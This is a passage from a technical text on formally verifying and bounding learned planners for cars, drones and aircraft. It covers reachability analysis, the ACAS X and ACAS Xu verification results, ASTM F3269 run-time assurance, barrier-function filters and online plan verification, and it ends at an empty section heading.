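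Many current tools combine these methods by starting with bounds that are quick to compute and splitting cases only where those bounds are too loose. Apart from rounding errors, a relaxation never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one. So when a tool reports that it could not prove a property, the developer still doesn't know whether the network violates it.

### Following the network and the vehicle together

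To get from a bound on one output to a bound on where the vehicle will be several seconds later, engineers calculate reachable sets. They start with all the states the vehicle might be in, bound the network's output over that set, and use the equations of motion to find every state the vehicle could reach next. Then they repeat the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the vehicle is safe for that many steps.

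Small overestimates accumulate from one step to the next. Suppose a car is travelling at between 10 and 11 m/s, and its network brakes harder at higher speeds, from 4 m/s² at 10 m/s to 6 m/s² at 11 m/s. After one second, a car that started at 10 m/s is travelling at 6 m/s, and one that started at 11 m/s is travelling at 5 m/s. If braking rises evenly with speed, the true range is 5 to 6 m/s. A tool that tracks only the separate ranges of speed and braking has to allow for the highest speed with the weakest braking, and the lowest speed with the strongest braking, which gives 4 to 7 m/s. This range is three times as wide as the true one, and the next step starts from it.

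Tools can limit this growth by recording how braking depends on speed, treating several steps as one long calculation, or dividing the starting set into smaller sets, but all of these take more computing time. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025), set-based tools can handle controllers with a few hundred neurons, while modern learned planners often have millions. In one of the paper's tests, a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons produced well-behaved trajectories in simulation, but its calculated reachable set grew without limit.

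Tools can handle much larger networks, including image classifiers, when they only have to determine whether a small change to one input alters one output. A developer who reads that a tool can verify large networks should check whether it solved only this narrower problem.

### Checking the ACAS X table against proved safe regions

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS follows rules about the geometry of flight paths, whereas its successor, ACAS X, developed by the FAA, gives advice that a computer found by optimisation. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works. The designers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, and a small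 penalty for each alert, since pilots would not accept a system that constantly interrupted them. The optimisation produces a table that scores every piece of advice in each situation. In flight, ACAS X looks up the situation, interpolates between entries, and generally gives the advice with the best score.

Nobody wrote the table's entries by hand, so a reviewer has much the same difficulty as with a trained network. The safety property is easier to state for aircraft than for cars. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

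In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the FAA's development team to identify a safe region for each piece of advice, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near mid-air collision. This let them avoid analysing the optimisation itself.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot receives an ACAS X advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after 3.1 seconds and is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe only if the aircraft are more than about 4,900 feet apart when the pilot receives it.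 A five-second delay adds 4,000 feet to that distance, even if the pilot flies level in the meantime. The model also allows for a pilot who first moves the wrong way.

Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near mid-air collision can occur in their model if each piece of advice is given within its safe region. The proof covers encounters of any length, with any number of advice changes. Like the RSS distance, a safe region is defined by a formula that uses the current state to account for the rest of the encounter, so checking a table entry takes only simple arithmetic.

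They then checked a version of the real table, called run 13, at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice was outside its safe region although different advice would have been safe. The other 97.7% includes points where no available advice could guarantee safety, so it is not a safety rate. Some grid points also describe situations that almost never occur, so 2.3% is not the share of real encounters in which pilots would get bad advice.

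In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If both pilots carried on, the aircraft would cross altitudes before they met and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they did. ACAS X tells the climbing pilot to stop climbing, which leads to a near mid-air collision about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this largely to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve it.

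In the model, sensors are perfect, aircraft do not turn, the intruder has no collision-avoidance system of its own, and the pilot must follow each piece of advice forever. In many of the counterexamples, ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later, so the count overstates the problem. But the comparison covers only the grid points, and interpolation between them can produce advice that differs from the advice at every surrounding point. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

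The 2016 paper accounted for later corrections by proving in which regions advice is acceptable as long as the system can still correct it in time. A reviewer should expect this kind of revision when a proof attempt produces billions of counterexamples, because some come from the model's conservative assumptions and others are real faults.

The safe regions do not depend on the table, which is the most useful feature of this work for a safety case. When the developers produce a new version, they have to repeat the comparison but not the proof. Engineers could use the same regions for a neural network that gives the same kinds of advice, but they would have to check continuous regions of inputs instead of a finite grid.

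### Forty-five networks and ten properties

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, gives horizontal advice. It can recommend a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second in either direction, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its table exceeded 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it.

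The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine ranges). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. Each concerns what a network outputs for a single set of inputs.

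| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
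| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties) | 1 for each | Proved for all |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

These calculations were difficult at the time. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the rounding caveat discussed earlier applies to its proofs too.

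The developers responded differently to the two false properties. In the last row, the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. In the second row, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. That may well be right, but they changed their minds about a requirement after seeing the result. A safety case should record such a decision and the reasons for it, so that an assessor can tell whether the property was badly chosen or merely inconvenient.

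Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the advice unchanged. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and tested five sizes of change, measured on the network's own input scale. At one input, the advice was stable for changes of up to 0.025 but not 0.05. At another, it was stable for changes of up to 0.1. So robustness at one point is poor evidence for robustness at another, even within one small network.

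None of the ten properties is "the aircraft do not collide". Turning when an intruder is directly ahead seems necessary for safety, but the turn can be too late or in the wrong direction, or later advice can reverse it. In the pedestrian example, a property of a single output is enough because a separate proof shows that full braking at the right moment keeps the car from hitting anyone. No such proof accompanied the ten properties. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved, to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

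### The same prototype in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the missing claim directly and made the problem as easy for the networks as they reasonably could. The drone has perfect sensors and follows all advice immediately and exactly. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The drone flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. They start more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, which is beyond the range at which the system becomes active.

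Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. Each network then behaves like a large table, so the tool can run it on every relevant grid cell instead of analysing the ReLUs. Bak and Tran divided the possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each one, a second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads there. If this process reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near mid-air collision.

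It usually found one in under a minute. Rounding might have caused the failure, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the near mid-air collisions still happened.

In one case, a slow drone starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way. A larger operating range might fix that. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder is approaching from behind and the drone is already moving clear of its path, but the networks' advice to turn sends it back in front of the intruder. In a third, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near mid-air collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the failure.

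They then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. When they restricted the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the proof succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. When they allowed speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a counterexample at 964. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, which is faster than airliners usually cruise. The proof therefore holds only in an operational design domain that hardly any drone would use.

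The proof covers the networks only when their inputs are rounded first. A developer could build the same rounding into the drone so that the proof applies to it, which usually reduces performance slightly. The proof also checks for near mid-air collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

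These results also show how much simulation can miss. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, under the same ideal assumptions. An average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near mid-air collision when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but the average was 0.07 when their heights were converging, so most batches found no failures in the converging case. The fastest drone in any simulated converging failure was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search had found a failure at 964.

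A single counterexample doesn't show how often pilots or drones would meet it, so a safety case still needs simulations as well as the search. An earlier study of the networks simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000.

### What the official ACAS X standards rest on

RTCA published the standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018 (DO-385) and the one for drones in 2020 (DO-386). Both specify lookup tables, so the failures of the prototype networks do not show that a drone built to the standard is unsafe. Engineers who still want to use the smaller networks have since proposed adding a safety net.

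The safety evidence for the standards comes mainly from flight tests and very large numbers of simulated encounters based on statistical models of real air traffic. The main measure is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system relative to the number without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure by preventing many collisions overall, yet still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter where the drone turned back into the intruder's path.

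The FAA sponsored the work by Jeannin and colleagues as part of ACAS X's development. The results led to design changes and gave the developers billions of difficult situations to use as tests. Formal methods therefore improved the system without becoming the main argument for its safety. A developer whose proof attempt fails can still use the attempt to improve the system, and the safety case can cite the faults that the team found and fixed as a result.

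### ForMuLA and aviation's learning-assurance objectives

DO-333 lets a proof replace some tests of conventional software, but it doesn't specify how much a proof about a trained network should count as evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined that question in a joint project, ForMuLA, and published their report in April 2023.

EASA has "learning assurance" objectives for machine-learned components. According to EASA, the ForMuLA project found that formal methods can help meet some of the objectives that concern a model's stability, robustness, and compliance with intended behaviour. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, Cofer (2023) explains that stability concerns small disturbances around the training data, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. Cofer describes formal methods as an "anticipated" means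 of compliance, but the ForMuLA report does not recommend any particular method or tool.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe how Collins verified a deep convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. The network is not a planner, and maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground. They wrote requirements such as stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties. Monotonicity here means, roughly, that signs of faster wear should never lengthen the predicted life. They then used a fast method based on bounds together with simulations that search for violations.

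Kirov and colleagues could not efficiently prove these properties for every possible input, so they proved them in the neighbourhood of each point in the test data. This is much stronger than testing the points alone, but it leaves gaps between the neighbourhoods. They left for future work how well the local results represent the global property. If a car maker did the same for a planner, it could claim that small sensor errors do not change the braking command near any recorded situation, but it could not claim this for a kind of junction missing from the recordings. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) have since used the verification tool Marabou to prove local robustness for networks that detect faults in satellites, and the same limit applies to their results.

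The main obstacle EASA reports is scale, particularly for networks with many inputs. According to Cofer, a small network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, might meet the objectives even at the highest level of criticality, with formal methods as one way to rule out unintended behaviour. Cofer concluded that complex networks, especially those that process images, could not yet meet the objectives. Networks like those in ACAS Xu would probably fall in the first group, and a planner that works from camera images in the second.

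Checking single outputs can reveal faults in even a small network before engineers try a closed-loop proof. Cofer reports that Collins used Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network from Boeing in this way. Marabou proved that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

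Later work has tried to cover the gaps between test points. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method from Collins that divides the entire input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. Where the proof fails, engineers generate more data and divide the region further. The method requires a network with few inputs and a known function for it to approximate. ACAS Xu has few inputs, and its original table supplies the right answers. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a project that built on ForMuLA, uses ACAS Xu as a test case in this way, aiming to train a model that fits the tables completely.

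A proof that a network matches the table supports the claim that the compression did no harm. The developer would still need something like the comparison by Jeannin and colleagues to show that the table was safe. The method can't be used on a planner for city driving, because nobody has a table of right answers to compare it with.

### Proofs around a planner that is too large to verify

Generative planners learn from examples to produce many different plausible paths. Some refine random noise step by step into a path, and others are vision-language models that read a picture and a written instruction. Nath and colleagues accept that nobody can verify such a planner directly, so they verify what happens after it produces a plan.

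Before deployment, the planner generates a path, which the method then treats as fixed. A second, much smaller network steers the vehicle along it. In most of the experiments, this tracking controller has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The tool combines a hundred steps of controller output and vehicle motion into one calculation and uses linear relaxations to find, for each step, a box that must contain the vehicle. If every box avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the method adds the path to a library of verified paths. During operation, the planner generates a new path, and the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library.

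The calculation took about two minutes for a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane and 36 minutes for a full three-dimensional drone with 12 state variables. The proof for the three-dimensional drone covers five seconds of flight around one spherical obstacle.

Nath and colleagues compared the verified paths with the paths the planners produced unaided. Of 126 paths from a planner that generates them by refining noise, 78.5% were safe when the simplified drone executed them directly and 94.4% when the tracking controller followed them. When a vision-language model planned for a wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 attempts were safe, even with the tracking controller. The verified library paths from the same starting positions were safe in every case the model allows.

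In another test, a million simulations of one path produced seven collisions, while the reachable set immediately overlapped the obstacle. Simulation can miss failures this rare, but an overlap alone doesn't prove that a collision is possible. The boxes are larger than the true reachable set, so a safe path can also fail the check. The developer loses some useful paths this way, but no unsafe path enters the library if the assumptions hold.

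A larger library lets the vehicle stay closer to what the planner wanted. If $p$ is the probability that a random path from the planner is close enough to a desired one, and nearby paths are all safe to track, then $C$ random draws include a suitable path with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-pC}.$$

With $p = 0.05$, for example, 60 draws give a probability of about 95%. This result concerns how faithfully the vehicle imitates the planner. The safety proof for each path doesn't depend on it.

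Developers can therefore claim in a safety case that a vehicle will follow a particular stored path to its goal without hitting any mapped obstacles, provided it starts within a stated set of positions and speeds and disturbances stay within a stated limit. They cannot claim that the generative planner is safe, but they don't need to, because the planner only chooses among paths that already have proofs. Retraining the planner leaves those proofs intact, but changing the tracking controller, or fitting a heavier battery that alters how the drone flies, invalidates them.

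The developer still has to justify the proof's assumptions. The vehicle must be able to tell whether it is inside the verified starting set, and the obstacle positions on the map must be correct. In some experiments, the equations of motion came from another neural network trained on simulated flights. The proof then applies to that network's model of the drone, and the developer needs a bound on how far the model differs from the real drone. Nath and colleagues also drove a real wheeled robot, which stayed inside the calculated boxes. That is encouraging, but a few runs cannot establish the disturbance limit.

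The safety case must also explain what the vehicle does when no verified path fits the situation. Nath and colleagues could check stored reachable sets against a new arrangement of obstacles in about 0.12 seconds, which helps when a box or a chair has moved. Moving traffic is much harder, because the proof would have to cover everything other vehicles might do during those five seconds. If the proof allowed for all the behaviour that developers should consider under IEEE 2846, no path in the library might pass the check on a busy street, and the car would need a verified way to stop.

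## Limiting a learned planner while it runs

A developer who cannot verify a planner can instead prove the parts around it. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches the planner and switches to a trusted fallback before the vehicle crosses a limit. The idea dates from the late 1990s, when control engineers proposed using a simple controller to protect a complex one, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*. Run-time assurance suits learned planners because the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. If the developer retrains or replaces the planner, the proof still holds as long as the monitor, the fallback and the vehicle stay the same.

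### The four parts of ASTM F3269-21

The standards body ASTM International wrote *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) mainly for drones. The standard uses "complex function" to mean anything that has not been through accepted aviation assurance, such as a learned planner or a component from the car industry. The developer surrounds this function with four parts that do need assurance.

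The input manager prepares data for the other parts. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and checks independent measurements against each other. For example, if the measured position jumps 30 metres in a tenth of a second while the speed sensor reads 10 m/s, one of the two is wrong. The input manager must also report the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on, because the monitor's safety margin has to allow for both.

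The safety monitor uses two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses it, run-time assurance has failed. The inner one is where the monitor selects the fallback. The gap between them must leave enough room to detect the problem, switch and recover. The monitor may check the planner's commands, the aircraft's behaviour or both. Checking only the behaviour is simpler, but the monitor then cannot react to a bad command until the aircraft has begun to follow it.

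The recovery function is the fallback. It may use only data from the input manager, must have a command ready when the monitor switches to it, and must keep the aircraft inside the outer limit. It can be slower or less comfortable than the planner, but Nagarajan and colleagues stress that it must work safely everywhere the planner operates.

Only the monitor controls the switch, which passes on commands from exactly one source at a time. The developer also has to show that changing sources doesn't cause a dangerous jolt.

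The required level of assurance comes from a safety assessment of what could happen if the planner failed. If its failure would call for Level A, the highest, all four parts need Level A, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. The planner itself doesn't have to meet any level. This is the main attraction, since a small hand-written monitor can meet DO-178C's objectives, with proofs replacing some of the tests. The standard warns developers not to use this to excuse a poor planner, which would keep triggering the fallback anyway.

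The standard also defines where the protection applies:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{recovery},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},j}\Big)$$

Each $D_{\text{recovery},i}$ is the set of states from which one fallback is assured to keep the aircraft safe, and each $D_{\text{monitor},j}$ is the set in which one monitor is assured to detect trouble. The aircraft may operate only where the two unions overlap. Read literally, a state counts as covered under the formula even if the monitor would choose the wrong fallback there. Suppose a drone has a parachute that needs height and a landing routine that needs light wind. High up in a strong wind, the state counts as covered, but the drone is safe only if the monitor picks the parachute. Nagarajan and colleagues word the condition more carefully, requiring a monitor that triggers a suitable fallback, and a reviewer should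 ask for evidence that the monitor does so.

### Ground-collision avoidance and a learning autopilot

One of the standard's examples is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter. Here the untrusted function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and hands control back once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. The US Air Force introduced the system on the F-16 in 2014–15 and on the F-35 in late 2019. A NASA presentation credited it with saving nine lives by then.

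This is good evidence that the architecture can work in service. But the ground is an unusually easy hazard to avoid because it doesn't move, maps show where it is, and the aircraft can usually escape by climbing, while a planner in city traffic has none of these advantages.

An FAA software specialist contributed another example, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. No proof about its weights would stay valid for long, so the safety argument rests entirely on the assured parts. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function takes over. If that isn't enough, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the controls.

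The pilot is therefore the hazard in one example and the last safeguard in the other, and the standard allows a human in either role. But a safety case that relies on a pilot as the fallback needs evidence of how quickly pilots notice a problem and react. This evidence mattered just as much for ACAS X.

### How far away the monitor must switch

Suppose a small delivery robot must never cross a fixed boundary. Its speed cannot exceed 10 m/s, and its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². The brakes can take hold up to 0.3 seconds after the robot gets too close, which includes the wait until the monitor's next check, the age of the sensor data, the calculation time and the brakes' delay. The measured distance to the boundary can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres.

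By the same formula as for the drone monitor under DO-333, the robot travels 3 metres before braking and 10 metres while stopping. Here the sensors may also place the boundary 0.5 metres too far away, so the monitor must switch when the measured distance falls to

$$3 + 10 + 0.5 = 13.5 \text{ metres}.$$

If all these assumptions hold, the robot always stops in time, whatever the planner commands. The speed cap needs its own trusted limiter, because the untrusted planner could otherwise accelerate past 10 m/s before the brakes take effect.

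Now suppose the sensing error can really reach 2 metres. When the monitor reads 13.5 metres, the boundary may be only 11.5 metres away. The robot needs 13 metres to react and stop, so it crosses the boundary at about 3.9 m/s and stops 1.5 metres past it. The proof is still correct, and the monitor, switch and brakes have all worked as designed. The developer can restore the guarantee by switching at 15 metres, or by capping the speed at 9.3 m/s and still switching at 13.5 metres.

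F3269-21 requires developers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The most useful documents for a reviewer are therefore the measurements behind the 0.3 seconds and the 0.5 metres, since the sum itself is quick to check.

### Correcting the planner's commands

A switch takes control away from the planner completely. A filter instead changes a command only as much as safety requires. The usual tool is a control barrier function, which measures how much room the vehicle has left. For a vehicle at speed $v$, a distance $d$ from an obstacle and with braking $b$, a simple choice is

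$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance that would remain after stopping. The vehicle can still stop in time as long as $h$ is at least zero. The filter lets $h$ shrink only in proportion to its current size, so that $dh/dt \ge -\gamma h$ for some chosen rate $\gamma$. This means $h$ can approach zero but never go below it. Since $d$ falls at speed $v$, the rule limits the acceleration $a$ to

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

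At a speed of 10 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s² and $\gamma$ of 1 per second, the planner may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 metres away. At 20 metres it may not accelerate at all, at 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. If the planner's command exceeds the limit, the filter applies the closest permitted command. Delays and sensing errors require extra distance, as they did for the switch.

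The proof has to show that a permitted command always exists. This is easy with one obstacle and strong brakes, but in traffic one limit can require braking for the car ahead while another forbids it because a lorry is close behind. The filter also needs an accurate model of how the vehicle responds to commands. *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability* (Llanes and Coogan) combines barrier functions with reachability analysis in a collision-avoidance package for drones. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) builds an assurance argument for a neural-network controller with a related filter, under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

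Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Before training, engineers use a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a forbidden state. The shield blocks those actions, which makes training on a real vehicle safer. A planner trained with a shield may also need fewer corrections later.

A planner trained behind a shield that blocks dangerous actions may not learn to avoid them, because it has never experienced their consequences. If the developer removes the shield after training, they cannot claim in the safety case that the planner will stay within the shield's limits. If the shield stays, it becomes a run-time filter and needs the same assurance as any other.

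### Verifying every plan before the car follows it

Most driving planners produce a path several seconds long, so a monitor can check the whole path before the car follows any of it. Althoff and Dolan tested an early version of this check on drives at Carnegie Mellon University in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). Pek and Althoff developed the idea further in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

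The car may follow only verified plans. When the planner proposes a path, the verifier calculates every place that other road users could legally reach. It then finds the last moment the car could leave the proposed path and still avoid all those places. From that point, it calculates an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable area. The verified plan is the safe first part of the proposed path followed by the emergency manoeuvre.

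If the verifier approves a new plan in time, the car adopts it. Otherwise the car continues with the previous verified plan and ends with that plan's emergency manoeuvre. A failed or late calculation therefore leads to a safe stop. This is a big advantage over verification before deployment, where the developer gets no answer if the tool runs out of time.

Pek and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. Pek and Althoff also drove a BMW 7-series test car with the verifier running, and some of these tests used random steering and acceleration commands. The results show that the protection doesn't rely on a competent planner. Pek and Althoff also concluded from recorded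 city traffic that the method did not make the car overly cautious. But recorded drivers do not react to the car, so the recordings cannot show whether its emergency manoeuvres would surprise the driver behind.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and it covers only "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others obey traffic rules. The prediction can adjust for a road user seen breaking the rules, but a driver who suddenly runs a red light may still hit the car. Pek and Althoff consider it an advantage that the car's operator could then show that the other driver broke the rules. As with RSS, a safety case still has to count the injuries from such crashes.

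Pek and Althoff avoided machine learning for the emergency manoeuvres because these need strict timing and must be auditable. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour, such as changing lanes, must supply an emergency path along with its plan, and a verifier checks that path against the worst-case movements of other traffic.

| Method | Response to an unsafe command | What the developer has to prove | Main difficulty |
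|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | The fallback takes over | The fallback works from every state in which the monitor may switch | One fallback has to suit many situations |
| Barrier-function filter | The filter applies the closest permitted command | A permitted command always exists and preserves the limit | Several limits can conflict |
| Shielding | The shield blocks the action | A safe action remains after every permitted one | The model must be simple enough to analyse |
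| Online verification | The car keeps to its last verified plan | Every verified plan ends in a lasting safe state | Predicting all road users in real time |

### Safety nets for ACAS Xu

The prototype ACAS Xu networks could steer drones into near mid-air collisions, but the tables they imitate are too large for many aircraft computers. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that uses networks wherever they provably agree with the tables and keeps the original table entries as a "safety net" everywhere else.

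To find the disagreements, Damour and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, with the table's grid points as corners. A box passed if all the advice the network could give inside it matched the table's advice for at least one corner. A fast tool that calculates bounds checked the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower exact tools took two to three days to check the boxes that the fast tool couldn't decide. In flight, a small module checks whether the current encounter lies in a failed box. If it does, the system reads the stored table entry. Otherwise, it runs the network. For the two best designs, the stored entries took up no more than 162 kB.

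The full problem would have had about 37 billion boxes, so Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude. They argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, but that is not enough to prove a claim about every encounter.

The assurance case has 120 elements, including a defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim might be false. The defeater is that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough to show that the system is acceptable. The case addresses this by comparing the hybrid with the table in simulated encounters. That is a sensible check on the hybrid as a replacement for the table, but it cannot show that the table itself is safe.

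In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues examined how the choice of network affects the size of the whole system. Using simplified, openly available versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, they compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored each disagreement.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
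| Grid points where the networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The vertical system has about 36 million grid points, so 2.23% of them is roughly 800,000 exceptions. Both systems would still fit in the 512 MB of memory on a current flight computer. A less accurate network needs a longer list of exceptions, and so more memory, but the advice at the grid points is still correct. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's proposed objectives. For instance, EASA wants a limit on how much worse a network performs on inputs outside its training data. Here, the developer has checked every permitted input, so the network never receives an input outside that data.

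This works because the system rounds each real encounter to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings for the full circle, so neighbouring bearings are 9 degrees apart on average. An aircraft 20,000 feet away could therefore be about 1,600 feet to one side of where the system places it, more than three times the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. Someone still has to show that advice guaranteed to be right for the rounded encounter is safe for the real one. Damour and colleagues' boxes are better in this respect because they cover the space between the points.

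The simplified horizontal system also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified system, and warn that a real system would be considerably larger. They ran their check on a workstation, so a developer should repeat it on the aircraft's processor in case rounding differs.

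Like Clavière's method, a safety net needs few inputs and a complete table of correct answers, which rules out city driving.

### The taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace applied the earlier 2017 edition of F3269 to a Boeing system for automated taxiing. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the system steers by that estimate. The safety requirements are to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping there needlessly.

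Three conventional monitors estimate the same sideways distance by other means. One uses GPS velocity, another finds the painted line in camera images by ordinary edge detection, and the third uses the aircraft's measured acceleration. A selector picks the monitor with the best confidence estimate. A "contingency manager" then uses the aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping point to command the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop every time the estimate is in doubt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed.

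Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software meets them. To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

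DARPA (2020), the Pentagon research agency that supported the work, reported that such technologies can "provably" enhance an aircraft's safety on the ground. The claim holds for the selector and contingency manager, but no proof covers the accuracy of the GPS or the edge detection. The demonstration used a few chosen failures, so a reviewer cannot tell from it how often the monitors would miss a problem or stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

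Collins later used a similar design for collision avoidance in flight. In Cofer's description, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route, and a selector predicts whether each route would keep the aircraft far enough from the other aircraft. The tests again included a deliberately defective network. Boeing has continued to work on taxiing. In 2025, according to Boeing (2025), engineers in a trailer sent commands to a Cessna at a NASA site while the pilots on board stayed mostly hands-off. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing's tests were part of a project with EASA to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI.

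### When no fallback is safe

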